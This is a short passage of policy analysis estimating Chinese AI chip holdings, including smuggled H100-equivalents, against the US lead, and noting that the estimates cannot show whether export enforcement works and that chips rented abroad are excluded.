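The US lead is large even allowing for all these uncertainties. Chinese companies had about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding 1.6 million, the top of the smuggling interval, would bring their total to only 2.7 million, or 13% of the world's. Smuggling could have given China more computing power than legal purchases and its own production combined, but the central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is well below 1.1 million.

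The estimates also can't show whether enforcement is working. Known cases could rise because smuggling has grown or because investigators have got better at finding it, and the model has no independent measure of the detection rate.

A country's share of chips is also a poor measure of the computing power its companies can use. Chinese developers rent chips in other countries, which the Chinese totals above exclude. A limit on chip exports to China could therefore reduce the number of chips there while Chinese companies continued to use more AI computing power.
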